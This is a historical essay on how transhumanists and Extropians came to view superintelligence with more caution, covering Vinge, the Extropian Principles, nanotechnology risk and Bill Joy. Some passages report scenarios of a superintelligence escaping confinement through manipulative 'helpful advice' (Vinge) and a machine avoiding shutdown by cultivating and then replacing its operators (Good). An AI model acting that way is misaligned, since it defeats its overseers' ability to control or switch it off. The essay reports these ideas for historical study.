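# How Technologists' Attitudes toward Superintelligence Shifted from Enthusiasm to Caution

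## Who were the transhumanists, extropians and early AGI researchers?

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. In the 1990s a few circles of transhumanists, many of whom knew each other only by email, came to think that superintelligence would decide the fate of every other invention. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Many of these transhumanists wanted it as soon as possible, and a few set out to build it. Over the next thirty years some of them, and many people they influenced, came to put safety first, and some now want development stopped. Others stayed enthusiastic, or lost their enthusiasm and later regained it.

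The would-be builders aimed first at AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can, unlike a chess program, which can do only one. The term spread in the 2000s; before that, writers in the 1990s mostly spoke of "human-equivalent" machines. The would-be builders cared so much about reaching human level because of a 1965 argument about what would happen next.

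### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now means a process in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. The process slows down if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the machine's ability.

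Good was both hopeful and uneasy. He opened by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, supplied the term "Singularity", which the enthusiasts adopted. He first used the idea in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. A decade later he wrote a paper on it for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon after. He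 would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain.

In his abstract, Vinge asked whether this could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He thought it was unavoidable. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, he argued, each advance in automation offered such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also disagreed with Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe through physical confinement or built-in rules. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think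 a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines.

Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad" in the same essay that gave enthusiasts their favourite word, "singularity". He named human extinction as one possibility, perhaps not the most frightening one, and described the competitive race that makes restraint so hard. He did think people could still set the initial conditions, and he recommended more work on intelligence amplification, which means making humans cleverer with computers and networks. He was not sure that this was safer. In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) conceded that amplified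 individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with an evolutionary history of fighting.

Vinge's prediction is less clear than his essay's fame suggests. In September 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, organised a discussion on the Extropians email list to clarify it. Hanson objected that economic progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that a century of ever faster computing had done little to growth rates. Vinge replied with two modest claims: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He also ranked his scenarios, putting a very sudden takeoff first and no Singularity second, the latter because programmers never learn to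 manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. That loose sense has stuck, and the Singularity now means the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence is created and the future becomes hard to predict.

### Fears older than the 1990s

People worried about thinking machines long before any of these groups existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become the dominant beings on Earth and urged people to destroy every one of them. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out all of humanity except one man. In 1951, Turing remarked that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is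 There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Good understood the problem better than his 1965 paper suggests. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had described how a machine could avoid being switched off. It could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom many extropians admired, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that humanity had to build them anyway, because only a large and capable culture could hope to survive asteroids, plagues and the eventual death of the sun.

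Muehlhauser set out to collect new ideas about catastrophe, so his timeline is a poor guide to how common they were. One reader complained in the comments that he had left out all the informed people who found such scenarios implausible. The timeline does show that the main worries were in print before most of the mailing lists existed. The later turn to caution happened within particular communities, whose members had access to much of the case for it from the start.

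### The Extropians

The Extropians were the most important of those communities. They were a largely libertarian transhumanist movement that began in California in the late 1980s. Max More, a British philosopher, founded the movement. According to The Observer (1995), More studied at Oxford, became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor to have his body frozen after death, and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. There he met Tom Morrow, and in the late summer of 1988 the two published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, printing 50 copies. They coined the title to mean the opposite of entropy. They went on to found the Extropy Institute. More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, a designer and writer on human enhancement, later co-edited an anthology in which they call the institute the first explicitly transhumanist organisation.

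In March 1997, More sent the email list a notice, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), offering membership at 30 dollars a year in a network that sought to overcome limits on "life, liberty, and boundless achievement". The institute's magazine covered life extension, smart drugs, encryption, competing currencies and how to abolish income tax. Machine intelligence appeared well down the list of topics, alongside artificial wombs and experimental communities. Superintelligence was one enthusiasm among many for the Extropians, and people who cared about it above everything else soon wanted email lists of their own.

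The institute held its first conference in 1994 and others in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, according to Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI as a field, gave the keynote in 1995. Most of the arguing happened by email, though. The Extropians list opened in 1991, and for most of 1993 it had more traffic than the Cypherpunks, the better-known list for cryptography activists. Wilson (1994) forwarded statistics in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* that show only 24 messages from 21 people over a stretch of late May and early June 1994, after some of the busiest posters had left.

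*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, citing Wikipedia, names Hanson, Drexler, Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's best-known participants. Bostrom and Yudkowsky matter most to the later history of caution. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, later wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American teenager when he joined. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, was another regular. In August 1997, days before the third conference, he arrived at More's home in California with friends from Sweden and Australia. In *MEDIA: EXTRO 3 on Wired News*, More (1997) looked forward to members matching faces to "long-familiar ideas and writing style".

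Some people interested in transhumanism disliked the Extropians' politics. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher with his own company, was friendly with several Extropians but sharply critical of their views. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) wrote that he thought the vast majority of them wanted to abolish government completely or almost completely, and that he found their indifference to anyone left behind by technology disturbing. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic in tone and welcomed transhumanists of any political view. Many people moved freely between the two groups.

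### From a mailing list to an institute

Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. He wanted to build what he called a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and is designed to improve itself. In the spring of 1999 he started a restricted list for people working towards the Singularity, who called themselves Singularitarians. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described them as wanting it "as fast as possible". He named the Extropians list as the new list's original parent.

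A more open list, SL4, followed, and its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank ideas about the future by how startling they are. The list was moderated and gave preference to advanced topics. Relations with the older group stayed warm. SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002 on the Extropy Institute's server, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited Extropians to drop by.

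Discussion among the Singularitarians led to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and its purpose has also changed. Goertzel, the critic of the Extropians, was its director of research from 2007 to 2010. The institute also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

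One member's path shows how closely these groups were linked. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows Wei Dai, a computer engineer, from the Cypherpunks (1994–96) to the Extropians (1997–2003), SL4 (2002–08) and then LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The same few hundred people could read each other's writing for fifteen years as they moved between these four communities.

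It is less clear whether Shane Legg, the New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, shared the extropians' outlook. According to the recollections in *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a former administrator of the Extropians list worked alongside him from 2001 to 2003 at a2i2, the entrepreneur Peter Voss's AI start-up. This connection is only weak evidence of Legg's own views, and the account was written down more than twenty years later.

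### What survives, and how far to trust it

The surviving archive of the original Extropians list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a pair of essays based on reading through the archive, describes being "constantly surprised" at how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential) was already there in 1996. But the archive only begins in 1996. When someone asked for older messages that August, More (1996) replied in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that nobody had archived the first five years and that the public archive was only a couple of weeks old. Some earlier fragments survive because people forwarded them, as Wilson did with the traffic figures of 1994. Any claim about what Extropians thought of AI in 1992 therefore rests largely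 on the magazine and on memory. There is also a later gap of about a year and a half between the old list's archive and that of its successor.

Later recollections are weaker evidence than messages written at the time. Someone who writes a memoir after a change of mind has reason to make the path to the new view look straight, or to make their earlier self look more foolish than they were. Someone who wrote an email in 1998 did not know how the story would end, and hundreds of readers could object the same day. Later accounts also disagree on basic facts. *The Subculture*, a later history, dates More and Morrow's founding of the Extropy Institute to 1990, while Bostrom's history of transhumanism dates it to 1992. Muehlhauser wrote that list members had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. When a reader pointed out that messages from 1996 and 1997 were in the public archive, Muehlhauser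 replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

Manifestos are useful because they are dated and deliberate, but their authors keep rewriting them. More's *Extropian Principles* had reached version 3.0 by 1998. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and had marked large parts of it obsolete by September, so a quotation from it needs a date and a version. Press reports are less reliable. After *Wired News* covered the 1997 conference, More told the list that he had no idea why the story included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, though he would be delighted if Brooks were an extropian.

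Emails from the time also contain mistakes. Yudkowsky's notice dates the launch of the Singularitarian list to "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and later chronologies repeat the date. But March 11th was a Thursday that year, while April 11th was a Sunday. He posted the notice in April, so he probably typed the wrong month.

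## Why did they welcome superintelligence?

Four arguments for superintelligence recur in the manifestos, articles and emails of the 1990s: it would end ageing, disease and poverty; the new machines would be humanity's children; people would merge with them; and earlier warnings about technology had mostly been false alarms. Few enthusiasts relied on all four, and the arguments fit together badly. For example, someone who wanted superintelligence in order to live for a thousand years would find little comfort in being replaced by robots, even if they were humanity's children. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, found a similar mixture in mostly American sources from the 1960s onward. Some transhumanists trusted individual freedom, some trusted the market to organise knowledge, and some added up everybody's interests over the long run. Each of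 the four arguments also depends on a guess about the character of the new minds, which people seldom spelled out.

### Every day of delay costs lives

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) called it absurd to meekly accept "natural" limits on lifespan. More expected biotechnology, nanotechnology and space travel, together with free markets, to remove limits on resources as well. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who addressed the Extropians' 1995 conference, had similar views. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), he observed that people's health often gives out before they achieve wisdom or wealth. He proposed replacing worn-out body parts, then augmenting the brain, and eventually replacing it entirely, using nanotechnology. The roboticist Hans Moravec, interviewed in *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), complained that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before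 their brains deteriorate.

They saw superintelligence as the fastest way to get all this. The argument is that ageing and disease have physical causes, which a mind far better than any human one would find and remove sooner than human researchers could. People go on dying until then, so bringing superintelligence forward by a day would save everyone who would have died that day. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025), a sympathiser's web page that dates back to the 1990s, puts the number of daily deaths at roughly 150,000, which comes to about 55 million a year. Munafo added this calculation in 2014 or later, while explaining a puzzle from a different decade, so it is poor evidence of how Extropians reasoned in 1996. But More's manifesto contains all its premises except the number of deaths.

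Many Extropians had a personal stake in the future. "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about. It's ourselves," More told a reporter in the Ottawa Citizen (1995). He was talking about the environment, which he wanted to preserve because he planned to be around to use it. Somebody who hopes to live long enough to see ageing cured has the same reason to care how soon the cure comes.

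Others thought that delay was dangerous in itself. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in 1998 that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. He believed in a coming singularity, he wrote, partly because the alternative was too awful to accept. (That is a reason to hope for one, and a weak reason to expect it.)

The calculation counts only the lives lost to delay. Suppose that a year's delay would have lowered the chance of everybody dying by one percentage point. With about six billion people alive in 1999, that year would have saved 60 million lives on average, slightly more than the 55 million lost to the delay. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if waiting reduces the danger very little, and in the 1990s few enthusiasts tried to estimate how much it would. They took for granted that the new minds would want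 to cure people. More's manifesto lists artificial intelligence with other useful technologies, including virtual reality and very large databases, which have no goals of their own.

### The machines are our children

Moravec worried about what would happen to humans but concluded that it was all right. His argument started from computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to match humans within forty years. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would develop along the same path as animal evolution. He compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computer power during the decade to allow something like a reptile, and robots that learn like mammals to follow over the next half century.

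In his later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that imitating a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, and that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too slow. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings of computer power. Power for a given price had been doubling every eighteen months, and more recently every year, so this would take twenty to thirty years. Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist writer, doubted that speed would be enough. He wrote in 1998 that if programmers could model a small insect today, a million times more computing power would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

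Moravec then argued that nobody would stop improving robots, because each improvement benefits the people who make them and the people who use them. He thought the robots would outperform humans, push them out of essential jobs, and might then, fairly quickly, "displace us from existence". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, which introduced his book *Robot*, he wrote that he was less alarmed by this than many people because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". A decade earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and denied that this was oblivion. He told Platt that robots would reach human level by 2040, expand into space and eventually absorb the Earth. Minsky answered the question in his own title in the same spirit: "Yes, but they will be our children."

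This is mainly an argument about value. If humanity's value lies in its knowledge and curiosity, and machines carry those on, then the loss of human bodies is no worse than the passing of any earlier generation. Many people would reject that premise. Parents generally hope their children will outlive them, which is different from hoping to be displaced by them while still alive.

Even someone who accepts the premise needs a reason to expect the machines to resemble their makers. Human children resemble their parents because they share genes and grow up in their parents' homes, but a machine does neither by default. Nick Bostrom saw this in 1998, when he was still an enthusiast. He thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He dismissed the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and take up a worthier goal, since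 that might be a fact about human psychology at most. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although it was hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. Bostrom therefore expected good machines because people would choose their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another enthusiast in the same discussion, expected them because he trusted a superior mind to work out what was good and improve on those values.

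### We will become the machines

Extropians mostly preferred merging with superior minds to being succeeded by them, as Moravec envisioned, because a person who merged would have no successor to fear. In 1996 More expected humans to evolve alongside "the products of our minds" and finally to merge with their technology. He wanted to examine "uploading", which he described as moving a personality from a biological body into a better one. The usual proposal is to copy the structure of a brain in enough detail that a computer can run it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* brought the idea of a gradual merger to a much larger audience.

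Uploading also had a technical attraction. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can work out how to write an intelligent program, engineers with good enough tools could instead upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. Vernor Vinge agreed that uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible, but he doubted that it would achieve much alone. A faster copy of a person would look superhuman from outside, but the person "would not become much greater" within. To become greater, the upload would have to be changed, and it would then be less clear who had survived.

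Chislenko acknowledged that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when every change is an improvement, and he called the prospect "death forward". His solution was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of oneself as a process. Vinge was less sure that this would work. A child in some sense contains the embryo it grew from, but he thought the change was too large to describe as the embryo moving along to better things. He raised the same problem about long life. He could imagine living for ten thousand years, but he thought anyone who lived for a billion would have to become something much greater than a person.

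The argument for merging therefore depends on new minds beginning as people and continuing to care about what those people cared about. This assumes less than Moravec did, because the minds start out human. But people would bring their rivalries with them, and Vinge had already warned that amplified people might become a sinister elite. Merging also wouldn't help if a machine built from scratch arrived first. Much of More's confidence depended on merging coming first, since he thought superintelligence would most likely come from combining humans and machines.

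### The prophets of doom had been wrong before

Extropians had grown up with forecasts of catastrophe, and Munafo interprets their whole philosophy as a response to those forecasts. His examples include Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Munafo argues that every such forecaster left out technological progress, since a larger population needs more food but also includes more inventors. In 1996 More attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe", and included the economist Julian Simon, Ehrlich's best-known opponent, on his recommended reading list.

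More combined this record with a theory of knowledge taken largely from free-market economics. According to this theory, no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to direct it, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. Prices combine those facts better than any committee can. If many people are free to try different things, some will fail, others will notice, and the failures will get corrected. A central authority makes one choice for everybody and discourages the criticism that would expose its mistakes. More called the result of free experiment "spontaneous order" and told the Ottawa Citizen that research on complex systems supported the idea. On this view, making superintelligence safe depends on free experiment and criticism, not on putting a few wise people in charge.

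The historical half of this argument is weaker than it looks. One of Munafo's examples is air pollution in the United States, which people had expected to keep getting worse. He credits regulation with part of the improvement, so at least one false prophecy was partly a warning that people heeded. A list of failed doomsday predictions is also biased, because no one would survive an extinction to record it.

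The part of the argument about experiment is better, but it assumes that the rest of the market survives a failed experiment and can learn from it. Extropians who applied the argument to superintelligence were therefore picturing many new minds, none much stronger than the rest, who would trade with each other and with humans and keep their contracts. Anders Sandberg gave the most careful defence of that picture in 1998. For one technology to give its first owner power over everyone else, he argued, it would have to be practically impossible to stop or hide from. The owner would also need a large enough lead to detect and block every rival, and would have to be willing to use that lead even if desperate groups hit back. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, since the United States could not keep them to itself. Sandberg thought superintelligence would not meet them either, because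 competing groups and early prototypes would come first.

### What More changed in the Principles, and when

The *Extropian Principles* are the closest thing the movement had to an official creed, and More's revisions give a dated record of its mood. Harvey Newstrom, a list member who looked for old copies in answer to a question, could find none earlier than 1992. This is how More's first principle developed:

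| Version | Name | Lifespan sought | Closing promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (August 1992) | Boundless Expansion | unlimited | "infinite existence" |
| 2.5 (1993) | Boundless Expansion | unlimited | "advancing without end" |
| 2.6 (1995 or January 1996) | Boundless Expansion | unlimited | "advancing without end" |
| 3.0 (1998) | Perpetual Progress | indefinite | "advancing without end" |
| 3.11 (2003) | Perpetual Progress | open-ended | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

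"Boundless expansion" meant removing every political and cultural limit, and every limit on intelligence, lifespan and how far people can travel from Earth. In the 1992 text, which survives in a copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, Extropians also seek "personal power". More had replaced this with "effectiveness" by version 2.5, which is reproduced in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy*.

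Max More's "dynamic optimism" was more a rule of conduct than a forecast. He distinguished it from faith, by which he meant waiting for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve one's problems. A dynamic optimist looks for opportunities and acts on them. The Observer reported that Extropians greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" They were supposed to acknowledge problems but not let them dominate their thinking. That is sensible advice for someone starting a company, but it is less useful for someone trying to find out whether a technology could kill everyone, because answering that question requires dwelling on it for a long time.

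The big revision came in 1998. On 4 September, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list to comment on a draft with seven principles instead of five and a style toned down to feel "more sober". A week later, More suggested "Practical Optimism", and on 21 October announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order". In the finished text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), "immortality" became "indefinite life spans", and humans would integrate technology into themselves rather than merge with it. The

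 text no longer included the attack on apocalyptic environmentalists, a prediction that society was evolving away from democracy, or a sentence saying that some Extropians expected a Singularity.

In October 2000 More told the list that "boundless expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake and made them picture paving over the universe, while "practical" stressed doing things instead of wishing for them. He was annoyed by the suggestion that he had given in to political correctness. One returning member, in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, mourned slogans that she had been "chanting over the years". More's explanation doesn't mention fear of machines, so the changes probably weren't the beginning of caution about AI. He may have dropped the sentence about the Singularity because he doubted it, as he was explaining elsewhere that year.

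*Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) went further in the same direction. It replaced the cry of "Forward! Upward! Outward!" with a suggestion to try again with a fresh approach. It dropped artificial intelligence from the list of technologies that would transform life, but kept "intelligent agents". Its introduction now mentioned "dangers" alongside opportunities. But More's endorsement of "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" was already in the 1996 text, in the same sentence as his refusal to "cringe before the unfamiliar".

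It is unclear how many Extropians believed all this. The day after More posted version 2.6 to the list, Hanson (1996) replied under the same subject line. In that reply, *The Extropian Principles*, he wondered how far members really shared More's attitudes. He suspected that they mainly shared technical understanding and a genuine excitement about the future.

### What they disagreed about in 1998

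Hanson's discussion of Vinge's Singularity supports him. Yudkowsky made fun of the discussion in a mock-biblical post in which the Singularity appears to a mathematician, an economist and a nanotechnologist, and each sees his own profession in it.

They argued most about speed. Yudkowsky had sketched a simple model in "Staring into the Singularity". Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Then computers as capable as those researchers take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years, but afterwards they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

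2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In Yudkowsky's model, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that doubling times had never responded to research effort in this way. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in doubling times, and nobody expected that twice as many computer researchers would halve them. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, faster minds only keep pace, every doubling still takes two years, and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of feedback, and that his real case rested on nanotechnology, quantum computing and better, rather than faster, thinking. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with more than human abilities.

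Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a very clever machine would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and persuade slower people to cooperate, so the jump from human level to far beyond it could take decades or even centuries.

They also disagreed about whether anyone could predict what such minds would do. Vinge had compared humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. Finney (1998) replied that a butterfly understands nothing about people but avoids large animals, which works well enough against a child with a net. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about their superiors. Bostrom made a stronger objection, arguing that if nobody can know anything about what follows a Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to make it go well. If the outcome is unpredictable, enthusiasts also can't promise that it will include a cure for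 ageing.

Sandberg worried that the gains would be shared unequally, because exponential growth also makes the gaps between people grow exponentially. He took some comfort from the spread of the mobile phone in Sweden, where it was nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s but a sizeable share of people owned one by 1998. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought most of humanity would take no part. Finney imagined a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead as fast as they could and those who hung back, and noted that such strains often end in catastrophe. Mike Lorrey, another list member, told people not to feel bad about falling behind, because there would always be "niches and reservations" for them.

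Vinge, whom the enthusiasts admired most, was among the more worried participants. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer", though he expected a fast one. He feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and both taking bigger risks as the race neared its end. He thought that might be "a real extinction event". He also admitted to a strong emotional response to Yudkowsky's claim that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and he distrusted the claim for that reason. He wrote that many of the most persuasive ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

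## How did fears about nanotechnology open the argument about risk?

Nanotechnology was the first technology that led the enthusiasts to treat human extinction as a practical problem, before most of them worried much about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build things atom by atom. He argued that they could provide much of what the Extropians wanted, including cures for most diseases, cheap goods, space travel and the repair of frozen bodies. He also explained at length how the same machines could destroy life on Earth. Extropians liked to answer predictions of doom by saying that the people making them had forgotten about technological progress, but this reply didn't work against Drexler, because his warning was based on that progress.

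### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler's basic machine is the "assembler", a device of molecular size that holds reactive molecules in place so that they bond where its designer wants. With the right instructions and materials, an assembler could build a copy of itself. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in a thousand seconds, after which both machines start again. Ten hours contain 36 rounds, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 68 billion. The copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw material long before.

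The danger comes from a replicator that can find raw material almost anywhere. Drexler described artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which nanotechnologists came to call the "grey goo" problem. Drexler pointed out that such machines might outcompete living things and still have no value. This is also a good objection to Hans Moravec's view of robots as humanity's children, since robots could displace people by competing better, without being valuable themselves.

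Engineers have several ways to prevent an accident of this kind, but a terrorist or a hostile government would leave the safeguards out. Drexler therefore proposed an "active shield", an artificial immune system that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Whether a shield could work depends on whether attack is easier than defence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought attack was considerably easier, and expected a period in which people could build destructive replicators but had no adequate shield. Governments would find it hard to police the building of replicators during that period, because it requires neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories.

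States could be as dangerous as terrorists. In a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, which grew out of Drexler's book, Mark Gubrud argued that nanotechnology would shorten warning times and abruptly shift the balance of power. Rivals would each have a reason to arm quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first.

All this assumed that assemblers were possible. Many scientists doubted it, and in 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work as Drexler described.

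### Safety rules for machines that did not exist

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 because they wanted people to work out sound ideas about nanotechnology before the public noticed it. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, argues that people's concern about long-term problems is limited and shouldn't be wasted on trivial or illusory ones.

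In February 1999 twelve people met for a weekend in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. They included Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, and Greg Burch, a lawyer and officer of the Extropy Institute. They modeled the guidelines on the rules that American biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily.

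The central rule in the Foresight Institute guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can achieve this by making a machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or by broadcasting its instructions from outside so that it cannot copy itself without them. They can also encrypt a machine's blueprint so that any copying error garbles all of it. This is meant to stop the machines from evolving, since a mutant would not work and so could not replicate.

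The group declined to endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. But the same people would presumably ignore voluntary guidelines too. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle answered that open research in democratic countries would pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes. The guidelines thus offered reasonable protection against careless engineers, but protection against everyone else depended on democratic countries developing the technology first.

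The participants were still debating whether their draft was ready for a wide audience when a much better-known technologist published his own warning.

### What frightened Bill Joy

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct. He was an unlikely person to make this argument because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

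Joy dated his unease to an evening in the autumn of 1998. He was in a hotel bar at a technology conference with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument with Searle from a panel Joy had missed. Kurzweil said people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

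Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was about to appear. The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, though Joy learned who had written it only when he turned the page. Kaczynski argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated to run without them. Turning them off would then "amount to suicide". If people did keep control, a small elite would own the machines and no longer need everybody else. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, and he started showing the passage to friends. One of them, the computer designer Danny Hillis, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

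Joy had known about the dangers of nanotechnology for more than a decade. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and came away feeling calm. At a Foresight conference in 1989 he told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that engineers could now make electronic components from single molecules. Joy concluded that computers would keep improving for another thirty years and that by 2030 they could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. Moravec had estimated the same gap between those computers and the human brain. When Joy reread Drexler's book, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of the section on dangers.

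By his own account, then, Joy changed his mind because of a new belief about timing. He already owned books that made the arguments. He was recalling events only a year or two old, so his account is better evidence than most later memoirs, though he had still had time to shape it into a good story.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy thought the new technologies differed from nuclear weapons because they could reproduce, so a single mistake could grow. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. They also required no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause destruction that had previously required a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing the technologies for profit, so nobody could confine the work to a few secret government laboratories.

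He considered two ways out before proposing his own. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the rest. Drexler's shield might suffer from something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. (Neil Jacobstein, who led the later work on the Foresight guidelines, granted this in 2006 but pointed out that our own immune systems have the same flaw and we are still better off with them.)

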